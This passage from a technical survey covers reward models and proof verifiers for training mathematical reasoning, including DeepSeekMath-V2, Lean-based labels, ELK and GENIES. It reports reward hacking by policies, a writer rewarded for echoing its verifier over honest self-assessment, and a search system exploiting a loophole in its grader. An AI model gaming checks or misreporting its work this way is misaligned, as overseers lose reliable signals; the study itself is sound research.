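uPRM finds errors less reliably than many supervised PRMs, yet it worked well as a reward, much as ScalePRM's better teacher had the lower F1 score. The paper cites a theoretical result in support. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. They prove that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast a policy learns, because learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If $V$ is the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses, averaged over the training prompts,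 the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$ as $V$ shrinks.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct. One reward model gives every correct response 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49. Its ranking is perfect, but the variance of its rewards is only 0.0001. A second model that gives correct responses 1 and wrong ones 0 has a variance of 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large, so the lower limit on training time is about 14 times shorter. The second model could therefore make some mistakes and the policy could still learn faster from it. GRPO would cancel this difference in variance by dividing by the standard deviation, but the algorithm in the uPRM experiments doesn't do this.

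Razin and colleagues tested the idea on chat prompts, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. They compressed its scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.111. A policy trained on this reward improved more slowly than policies trained on learned reward models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63, even though those models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model even worked better than training on the ground-truth reward. With longer training, the ground-truth reward of policies trained on learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

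This result may help explain how uPRM could beat reference answers. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer has a variance of only 0.0475. Most groups of eight responses to such a problem contain no success, but a PRM can still rank the failures. The uPRM paper doesn't report the variance of its rewards, so this is a conjecture.

The theorem can't explain why uPRM outlasted sPRM, because it concerns the speed of learning and sPRM's problem was reward hacking. Razin and colleagues take the conventional view that more accurate reward models are usually harder to hack. Accuracy also matters more for reranking, where they prove that a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for best-of-n.

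They also show that the best reward model for one policy can train another slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the second policy tends to write. A benchmark of fixed solutions can't detect this, but measuring the spread of scores on a policy's own responses can, without labels. A wide spread doesn't help, though, if the reward model ranks the responses incorrectly.

### Where the knowledge comes from

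Without labels, the ability to tell right steps from wrong ones must already be in the language model. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse a family of methods that, like uPRM, look for jointly predictable answers. They argue that the supervision comes from the model's original training, so the pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised. In their theory, such methods succeed when the model's predictions already approximate the truth well.

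Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also had later training. The paper says this training involved no step labels, which leaves open whether it involved mathematics problems with known answers. The prompts were also familiar, since PRM800K and the reinforcement learning runs both drew their problems from MATH.

Wen and colleagues trained a reward model for chat on labels that a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet had generated itself, then used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. To test the method's limits, they also devised a task that should be impossible, in which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the pretrained model does not otherwise rate poems higher for mentioning the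 sun.

uPRM might also fail to learn a standard of proof used only in one specialist field. Canavan and colleagues tested other label-free methods under two further conditions that may well arise with unlabelled prompts. In some tests, nearly all the training examples were correct. In others, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no right answer, to see whether the methods would give confident predictions for the mathematics and uncertain ones for the politics. No method was reliable in either case. They did not test uPRM, but it could have trouble with both. If nearly every solution in a batch were correct, its penalty for uniform labels would lower the score of the true labels. Its scoring formula also requires every step to be marked "+" or "−", even if the step can't be judged, and a probability of 0.5 could mean either that the step is doubtful or that the model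 can't assess it.

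## A proof verifier that labels new proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

The problems used to train ScalePRM and uPRM had short final answers, though the trainers ignored them. A proof problem has no such answer. It already states the conclusion, so any attempt can end with the right statement even if its argument is wrong. For example, a student asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even might write that the claim holds because 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16. The conclusion is true, but two examples don't prove it for every pair of odd numbers.

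Trainers therefore can't make labels for proofs by comparing final answers or voting on them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a language model to mark proofs and used its marks as the reward for training a model to write them. DeepSeek had earlier listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in the report on R1. The verifier reads a whole proof, lists its faults and then gives a single score. Like a PRM, it has to find the mistakes, but it doesn't score each step.

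### Learning to mark a proof

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads and problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so they had it revise them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

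The verifier learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. It saw the problem, the proof and the marking rules, but no reference solution. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward is

$$1-|s'-s|,$$

provided that the response has the right format. Giving 1 to a proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.5, and giving 1 to a proof that deserves 0 earns nothing.

### Checking the checker

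This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can receive the full reward even if the error it reports doesn't exist. For example, a proof might deserve 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that misses the division but reports an imaginary error in another line still receives the full reward if it gives the proof 0.

Experts therefore also rated some of the verifier's written analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate.

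The meta-verifier that produced both of those averages had also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement could come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier, as a policy can exploit a PRM. Expert ratings of the later analyses would settle this, but the paper reports none.

The argument for a second check is that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, because the report gives its location. The researchers also trained the verifier to act as the meta-verifier, so one model can both report faults and review the reports. If it makes a mistake about a theorem in one role, it may well make the same mistake in the other.

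### Rewarding the writer's self-assessment

The proof writer starts from the verifier's weights and trains on the same 17,503 problems, with the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the writer tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws in it. The researchers therefore added the self-assessment to the reward:

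$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,q\,(1-|s'-s|).$$

$s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and $q$ is the meta-verification rating of the written self-assessment. The table shows the reward when $q$ is 1.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
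| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

If a proof has a fatal flaw and the verifier finds it, the writer receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for hiding it. If the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof 1, the writer receives at most 0.76 for scoring its own proof 0, but can receive the full 1 for claiming the proof is complete. The reward therefore encourages the writer to agree with the verifier, even when an honest self-assessment would differ.

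### Labels without experts

As the writer improved, its mistakes became more subtle and experts needed longer to mark its proofs. The researchers at first helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses. They then automated the marking with this rule:

1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times.
2. Each analysis that reports a fault, with a score of 0 or 0.5, goes through meta-verification $m$ times. It counts as valid if a majority of these reviews confirm its findings.
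3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the label is 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

Suppose ten analyses give a proof 0.5 for a genuine gap and one gives it 0 for an imaginary error. The lowest score is 0, but meta-verification rejects the only analysis that gave it, so the label can't be 0. It can't be 1 either, because the gap is real, so the last rule applies.

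In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. According to the paper, quality checks showed that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. The paper doesn't give the number of labels checked, the rate of agreement, or the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$.

The verifier then trains on the new labels. If it detects a flaw in only one reading out of five, the proof can still receive a label of 0, and training on that label should make the verifier detect such flaws more often in a single reading. A flaw found in a minority of readings can therefore determine the label if the second check confirms it, whereas methods such as TTRL reinforce the answer a model already gives most often.

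If the verifier never detects a flaw in a proof, the proof receives a label of 1. Training then rewards the verifier for accepting the proof and gives the proof writer a full reward for it, so the writer learns to produce more like it. Experts are unlikely to catch the flaw, because the rule sends them only disputed proofs. The quality checks were therefore an important safeguard, and their size matters.

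### Sixty-four checks

DeepSeekMath-V2 checks each proof 64 times when it searches for solutions to the hardest problems. Suppose the labelling rule also used 64 checks. If each check independently has a 20% chance of detecting a particular flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is $0.8^{64}$, which is less than one in a million. But if the verifier cannot detect the flaw, every check will miss it, however many are run. Shared errors limit ScalePRM's step votes in the same way.

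False alarms also accumulate. If each reading of a sound proof has a 2% chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, the probability that at least one of the 64 does so is $1-0.98^{64}$, or 73%. The rule therefore needs the second check, meta-verification. If that confirms only one false alarm in twenty, the chance of a confirmed false alarm falls to 0.1% per reading. When one confirmed objection is enough to fail a proof, the rule then labels about 6% of sound proofs as faulty.

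Counting the objections would not reliably distinguish these false alarms from a subtle flaw, because a flaw that the verifier detects in 2% of its readings produces about as many objections. A person or a model has to read the objections.

Huang and colleagues reject a proof if any check reports a flaw, and they found a more efficient way to use repeated checks. In their progressive method, the model checks the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. They tested GPT-5-mini on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades. With one ordinary check, the model accepted 92% of the correct proofs and, judging by the reported F1 score, rejected about 66% of the flawed ones. With up to seven progressive checks, it accepted 85% of the correct proofs and rejected 82% of the flawed ones.

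They also had Gemini 3 Pro write and revise solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 13 out of 42 without checking, 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof in each round, and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive checks also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated checks.

### Competition results

The strongest evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from proofs that human experts graded. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

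| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, the system scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Every problem that the experts judged fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. For the others, the system typically identified the real faults in its own proofs, which suggests that passing every check was a good sign of correctness on these problems.

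Experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 61.9% on the harder half, compared with 65% for the Google system that reached gold at IMO 2025. The paper estimates that DeepSeekMath-V2's search can cost up to $3,000 per problem.

Two other results rely on the system's own verifier. On 91 problems comparable to those in a Chinese high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. On problems shortlisted for IMO 2024, its proofs scored higher after more rounds of revision. The first comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2, because its writer had trained to score well with this verifier and the other models had not. The marking was also lenient, because it used a majority vote of eight analyses, so a proof could pass even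 if a few of them identified a real flaw.

These competitions no longer test the limit of what AI can do. The best AI systems at IMO 2025 scored 35 out of 42 (the same 83.3%). Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI model to achieve a perfect score, at IMO 2026.

### Wrong proofs that pass every check

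Several teams have built on DeepSeekMath-V2. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure for writing, checking and revising proofs to a smaller model. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains a verifier on a large set of machine-made labels that people audited. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe the best-documented successor, NVIDIA's entry for IMO 2026, in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They kept most of DeepSeekMath-V2's reward but dropped the self-assessment term. Official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold.

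The system's own verifier and a separate jury of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had both estimated about 32 points. The difference from the official score came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both gave too much credit to proofs that the official graders awarded one point each. Using judges from different companies did not remove the error. But the system kept searching on both problems until time ran out, so apparently neither proof had passed the unanimous vote that ends a search.

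Moshkov and colleagues also measured how often such votes are wrong, using 300 proofs from 30 practice problems. The judges were three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general-purpose model, one fine-tuned on examples of writing and checking proofs, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. Each judged every proof eight times.

| Judges | Full scores required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
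|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Requiring all 16 scores to be full marks kept out nearly all the wrong proofs but also rejected four in five correct ones. Rejecting correct proofs is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof can still be revised, while a wrongly accepted one ends the search. It would be a more serious problem in training, because most correct proofs would receive no reward.

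One wrong proof received full scores in all 24 judgments. It relied on a symmetry that did not hold, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. No threshold could have excluded it without excluding every other accepted proof. The true rate of such errors may be higher than the rate in the table, because the jury of three models decided which proofs were correct, and the same jury had graded too leniently at IMO 2026.

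Searching by repeated revision can itself lead to a wrong proof that the grader accepts, which Dang and colleagues call a "cognitive well". In an earlier system, the internal grader gave full marks five times in a row to solutions of 28 out of 30 hard problems. A grader that had the reference solutions judged most of those solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the failure to a loophole in the internal grader's instructions, which the system had come to exploit through revision, without any training.

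A larger search also makes it more likely that a flawed proof passes every check. In DeepSeekMath-V2, each round of revision produces 512 new proofs. Suppose that all of them are wrong and that each check has an independent 10% chance of detecting the flaw. A given proof passes all 64 checks with probability $0.9^{64}$, or 0.12%, but the chance that at least one of the 512 passes is 45%.

Dang and colleagues address this by taking a doubtful claim out of the proof and giving it to a fresh copy of the model as a separate problem. Another copy tries to prove the opposite. If the opposite is true, the system can abandon the argument that depended on the claim. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, their method scored 87.6% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, at about $9 per problem. An automatic grader with reference solutions gave that score, so it isn't directly comparable with the 61.9% given by experts.

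### Olympiad graders and research referees

Grading proofs takes some judgement, even for experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into reference solutions from the 2025 United States olympiad and had two experts grade each of the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 language models agreed with the human grades.

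Research-level proofs are a harder test, and closer to what a trainer would face with genuinely unlabelled prompts. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) presents ten problems that arose in mathematicians' own work and whose solutions were unpublished. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that four AI systems submitted 39 solutions and that at least two referees reported on each. In a third batch, released in October 2026, a blank solution scored zero for correctness and an incorrect one could score below zero, to account for the time experts lose reading a wrong proof.

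*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic verifiers on 16 solutions from the second batch on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of the solutions were flawed, with 24 errors between them. In a single reading, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and about three-quarters of its objections matched one of them. Repeated readings found almost no more. If each reading had an independent 54% chance of catching each error, two readings would have found 79%. Most of the missed errors therefore look like ones that GPT-5.5 would keep missing, even in 64 checks.

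Barkallah and colleagues did better by having a language model rewrite the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each one separately. In one olympiad proof, an earlier result showed that a set couldn't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma used this as if all the non-zero members had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The mismatch is easier to see when the earlier result is written next to the lemma that uses it. On the research solutions, this method found 66% of the errors in one pass and 71% after repeated checks.

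They also tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, the ordinary reading and the modular method each missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors. Both methods also reported several other errors per paper, though some may be real mistakes that the authors never mentioned.

DeepSeekMath-V2's marking rules would need to change for research papers. They deny full marks to any proof that cites a result without also proving it. This is workable for olympiad problems, but most research papers rely on published theorems. A verifier for research would have to judge whether each cited theorem exists and applies, and experts would have to mark new examples to train it.

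### Letting Lean check the steps

A proof assistant checks proofs without a learned judge. In Lean, the most widely used one in AI research, the user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step against fixed rules. If the theorem is formalised correctly, any proof that passes is correct. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this feedback as a reward for individual steps of a formal proof. The software around the checker must also be sound. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), loopholes in that software inflated the training scores until the developers closed them.

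The difficulty is translating the mathematics into Lean. Its libraries don't cover much of current research, and Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising research can take experts months or years. A formal statement can also differ from the intended one, and Lean can't detect that.

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. They started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote each proof step once in words and once in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". A second model call then judged whether the mathematics had failed or only the Lean code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled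 steps, without any human marking.

The researchers trained two 4-billion-parameter verifiers for the same number of updates, one on these labels and the other on the human labels in PRM800K. Both write out their reasoning before marking each step. The tests use different measures of accuracy, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Before training | PRM800K labels | Lean labels |
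|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The Lean labels gave better results than the PRM800K labels on four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the Lean training data, so Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence about proofs in general. The PRM800K labels did better on ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions to problems much like those in PRM800K. The gains were small when the verifiers had to choose among 16 olympiad proofs. The Lean-trained verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the other verifier and 32.4% for a random choice.

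The labels also contain many errors, nearly all of them correct proofs labelled incorrect. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Often the step was sound and only its Lean version had failed. After the researchers removed the worst categories of failure, the auditor still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest remaining categories. A passing Lean check is therefore much stronger evidence about a step than a failing one.

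Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. Some of the advantage over PRM800K may therefore come from training on proofs instead of short-answer solutions, and the experiment can't show whether Lean's labels are better than the kind DeepSeekMath-V2 makes for itself.

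## Checking the reward model where no labels exist

A trainer can measure a PRM's accuracy only on labelled solutions. High accuracy on these doesn't determine how the PRM will score other solutions, because more than one scoring rule can fit the same labels.

### Four rules that fit the same labels

A PRM might give a step a high score because the step is correct, because it can still lead to the right answer, because a human marker would approve it, or because it resembles steps that markers have approved before. These four criteria usually give the same score on a routine solution to a school problem, but they can give different scores on other problems.

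One example problem is to find the smallest positive whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. The answer is 40. Suppose a marker checks the arithmetic in the following solution and tests its general claims on a few small numbers.

| Line of the solution | Correct | Answer reachable | Marker approves | Resembles approved steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expression equals n(n + 1) + 41, so 41 divides it whenever 41 divides n(n + 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
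| This first happens at n = 40, where the value is 41² = 1,861 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The value is composite only when 41 divides it, so the answer is 40 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The second line contains a slip, since 41² is 1,681. The line looks like thousands of correct lines of arithmetic, and the slip doesn't affect the answer. The last line makes a sweeping claim, which is rarer in worked solutions. The claim is false, because at n = 44 the value is 2,021, which is 43 × 47. But it holds for every n up to 43, so a marker who tries small numbers won't find the error. Each rule gives the solution different marks.

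The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The labels affect a PRM only through how well its scores match them on the labelled solutions.
2. Several rules match those labels about equally well.
3. The rules disagree on some solutions to unlabelled prompts.
4. The labels alone therefore don't determine how the PRM will score those solutions.

The PRM may still learn the right rule, but something other than the labels has to determine which rule it learns, such as what the language model learned in pretraining (its original training on a huge body of text). A trainer can weaken the second premise by adding labelled solutions on which the rules disagree. For example, solutions that reach the right answer through a false step distinguish correctness from reachability. But human labels can't distinguish correctness from human approval, because where the markers are mistaken,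 the labels fit approval better than correctness.

Optimists reply that pretraining makes correctness the natural rule to learn. Being able to tell a valid step from an invalid one helps a model predict textbooks and worked solutions, so a pretrained model may already have something close to the concept of correctness. The labels then only need to train it to score steps by that concept. Hase and colleagues explain in a similar way why easy training data works so well.

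The best-known pessimistic case is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The system may have detected the theft, so its developers train a component called the reporter to answer questions about the vault, but only on cases where people know the answer. The reporter might learn to report what the system has detected, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both would give the right answers throughout training and differ only when the camera has fooled the people. In the same way, a PRM trained on human marks might score an olympiad proof by whether it would convince the markers.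 The report looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so it doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

### What reward models learned in 2023

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested which rules reward models learn. Their models, built on LLaMA with up to 30 billion parameters, chose which of two responses followed an instruction better. The researchers trained each model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, across 69 such shifts.

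The models did very well on many of the shifts, but much worse on those that tested for specific wrong rules. A model trained on Python programming chose correctly on 84% of questions about American history. After training on ordinary instructions, however, models often preferred a disobedient response if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying.

When the reward models made mistakes, they tended to pick the response with lower perplexity, which is the one a language model predicts more easily. Over all the shifts, the largest model made the same choice in 70% of cases as a rule that always picks the response with lower perplexity. It picked the better response in only 66% of cases.

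Clymer and colleagues doubt that the models had learned to use perplexity itself. If the models had, they should have followed it most closely when it had worked best in training, but how closely they followed it had a correlation of only 0.2 with how well it had worked. The researchers suggest that training more easily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though they call their evidence for this weak.

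They then collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared several training methods. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which scores a response by a direction in the model's internal activations, but it did little better than guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than Mass Mean Shift when trained and tested on the same kind of data (94% compared with 86%), but it transferred less well. Larger models did better on the shifts between subjects but no better on those designed to expose wrong rules.

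These results suggest that pretraining helps determine which rule a model learns, but that it can favour what is common in text over what is correct. The models are old and judged whole responses, so the figures are weak evidence about a current PRM. Later evidence is mixed. In 2026, exclamation marks misled the probe that Canavan and colleagues had trained on easy comparisons. But the verifiers trained on Lean's labels also came much closer to experts' marks on olympiad proofs, as the optimists would expect.

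### Hiding the labels of a harder set

When labels are missing, Clymer and colleagues propose testing the reward model on a labelled distribution shift that resembles the one it will face. A trainer who wants to use a PRM on unsolved problems can hold out the labels of the hardest solved problems available and measure how far the PRM's accuracy falls on them. Sun and colleagues used this design with the harder levels of MATH.

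The labels used for this check can't inform any decision, including when to stop training and where to set the cut-off for a wrong step. They also have to be step labels because, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out, a correct final answer doesn't mean the steps that led to it were correct.

A trainer could run rehearsals of this kind on small models first to compare methods. Across the 69 shifts in GENIES, the accuracy of a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the 30-billion-parameter model, and the correlation for a 3-billion-parameter model was 0.74. However, these models differ in size by at most a factor of ten.

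The weakness of this check is that accuracy on the hardest labelled problems may not carry over to the unlabelled ones. The larger Qwen PRM scored less than half as high on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench, and a trainer who had tested it only on ProcessBench would have had no warning of the drop. A hidden test set also measures average accuracy, whereas Clymer and colleagues note that a reward model used for training has to be reliable even in the worst case, because the policy may learn to exploit its weaknesses. A better check would include a full training run on the harder set, with the hidden labels used only afterwards to see whether accuracy kept pace with the reward model's score.

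### Auditing a random sample

If experts can mark solutions to the unlabelled prompts, even slowly, they can check a random sample. Suppose that they mark 100 of the solutions that the PRM accepts and find 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 12%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{100}}=0.032,$$

so the 95% margin is about 6 percentage points either way. Marking 400 solutions would halve the margin. If the experts find no errors in 100, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a sample of that size would contain no errors one time in twenty.

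An audit uses the prompts and solutions of interest, so it doesn't rely on their similarity to other problems. But at the pace of the experts who marked Hard2Verify, auditing 100 solutions would take more than 250 hours. Experts also miss errors. If they notice only two-thirds of them and find 12, there are about 18 in total.

Audit results go out of date as the policy changes, so a single audit can mislead. In the earlier example of a mistake that the PRM always accepts, 100 accepted solutions would contain about 13 errors at the start of training, 3 after five rounds and 12 after twenty. The first and last counts are almost the same, but at the start most of the errors are ordinary mistakes that training will remove, while after twenty rounds they are all the same mistake and accuracy is already falling. Experts should therefore record what kind of error they find, and a trainer should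 repeat the audit during training.

A trainer who audits a reward model often enough will eventually see a good result by luck. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem. It acts on a language model's output only if a score passes a threshold, and it loosens the threshold only when the evidence shows that the error rate will stay below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds however often anyone looks. It also holds if a checker examines only a random share of the cases, but the bound on the expected delay before the system can approve a new threshold then grows in inverse proportion to that share, so checking one case in ten makes the bound ten times as long.

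If the checker skips the cases that the system declines to act on, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold can never be loosened, because nobody learns whether the rejected outputs were good. Experts checking a PRM should therefore sample rejected solutions as well as accepted ones, since an audit of accepted solutions alone can't show whether the PRM is rejecting most of the correct solutions.

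### Is a score of 0.8 right 80% of the time?

A PRM is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of success, so that steps with a score of 0.8 succeed 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups steps by score, takes the gap between the average score and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 steps have an average score of 0.9 and a success rate of 75%, and 40 have an average score of 0.5 and a success rate of 40%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13.

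In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration error of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM with six policies. They compared its scores with Monte Carlo estimates of how often each policy reached the right answer from a given step. The error was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500 and between 0.24 and 0.51 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of it came from the PRM overestimating the policy's chance of success.

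Calibration matters little for reranking, which uses only the order of the scores, but it matters a great deal for any decision that treats a score as a probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is $\log 0.01/\log(1-p)$, rounded up, which gives 2 attempts if $p$ is 0.9 and 44 if it is 0.1. Park and colleagues used the PRM's original scores to set the number of solutions to sample, up to 64, which resulted in about one per MATH500 problem. A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy then solved 22.8% of the problems, compared with 47.6% using all 64.

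To fix this, they retrained the PRM's output layer on 500 MATH problems to predict a range for the success rate instead of a single value. With the corrected scores, the same policy reached 46.2% while using 64% of the samples. The correction needs reference answers only for the MATH problems, and it seemed to carry over to AIME, where the calibration error fell below 0.10 for every policy.

That last result was easy to achieve because the Llama policy solved fewer than 1% of the AIME problems. A PRM that scored every step near zero would have had almost no calibration error, even if it told good steps from bad ones no better than chance. On another measure, which gives each group of scores equal weight, errors on AIME were still 0.13 to 0.40 after the correction.

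Some of the Qwen PRM's apparent overconfidence may come from the difference between correctness and reachability. If an opening is correct but the policy can't finish the problem, a high score counts as an overestimate here. This difference can't explain everything, because the Math-Shepherd PRM was also too optimistic, even though its labels measure reachability.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of such errors. Let $r$ be the PRM's score for a step, $q_1$ the chance of success for the policy that produced the training labels, and $q_2$ the chance for the policy now in use. Then

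$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

If the PRM's score is 0.8, and the labelling policy would succeed 70% of the time but the current policy only 40%, then the PRM's own error accounts for 0.1 of the overestimate and the change of policy for 0.3. In tests on mathematical problems with pictures, the PRM's own error was much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. Switching to a weaker policy led to overestimates even on a familiar dataset.

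They reduced both by giving the PRM several output layers, called heads, and combining their scores. The combination gives more weight to heads that were reliable on held-out data and to heads with lower scores. This lowered the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. Favouring lower scores makes the combined score more cautious when the heads disagree, but if every head gives a bad step 0.9, the combined score is 0.9 whatever the weights.

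All these studies measured calibration on problems with known answers. A trainer can apply a correction learned from labelled prompts to an unlabelled one, but needs an audit to find out whether it worked.

### Disagreement between reward models

Several reward models can score the same step without any labels, and a large disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. It is less clear that agreement is a sign of accuracy. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error. Using disagreement to choose which examples people should label gave no significant improvement over choosing at random.

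In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM with many heads on 100,000 solutions. They asked a stronger language model for labels only when the heads disagreed or their average score was not close to 0 or 1. With half of the labels, the PRM reached an F1 score of 67.3 on ProcessBench, the same as with all of them and 3.3 points higher than a PRM trained on a random half. Using disagreement and low confidence together worked better than using either alone.

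This shows that the doubtful cases were more useful to label, but nobody separately checked whether the confident cases were correct. The heads also shared one language model and the same training labels, so a mistake in either could affect all of them. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and the judges in Kohli's and Moshkov's experiments made many of the same mistakes.

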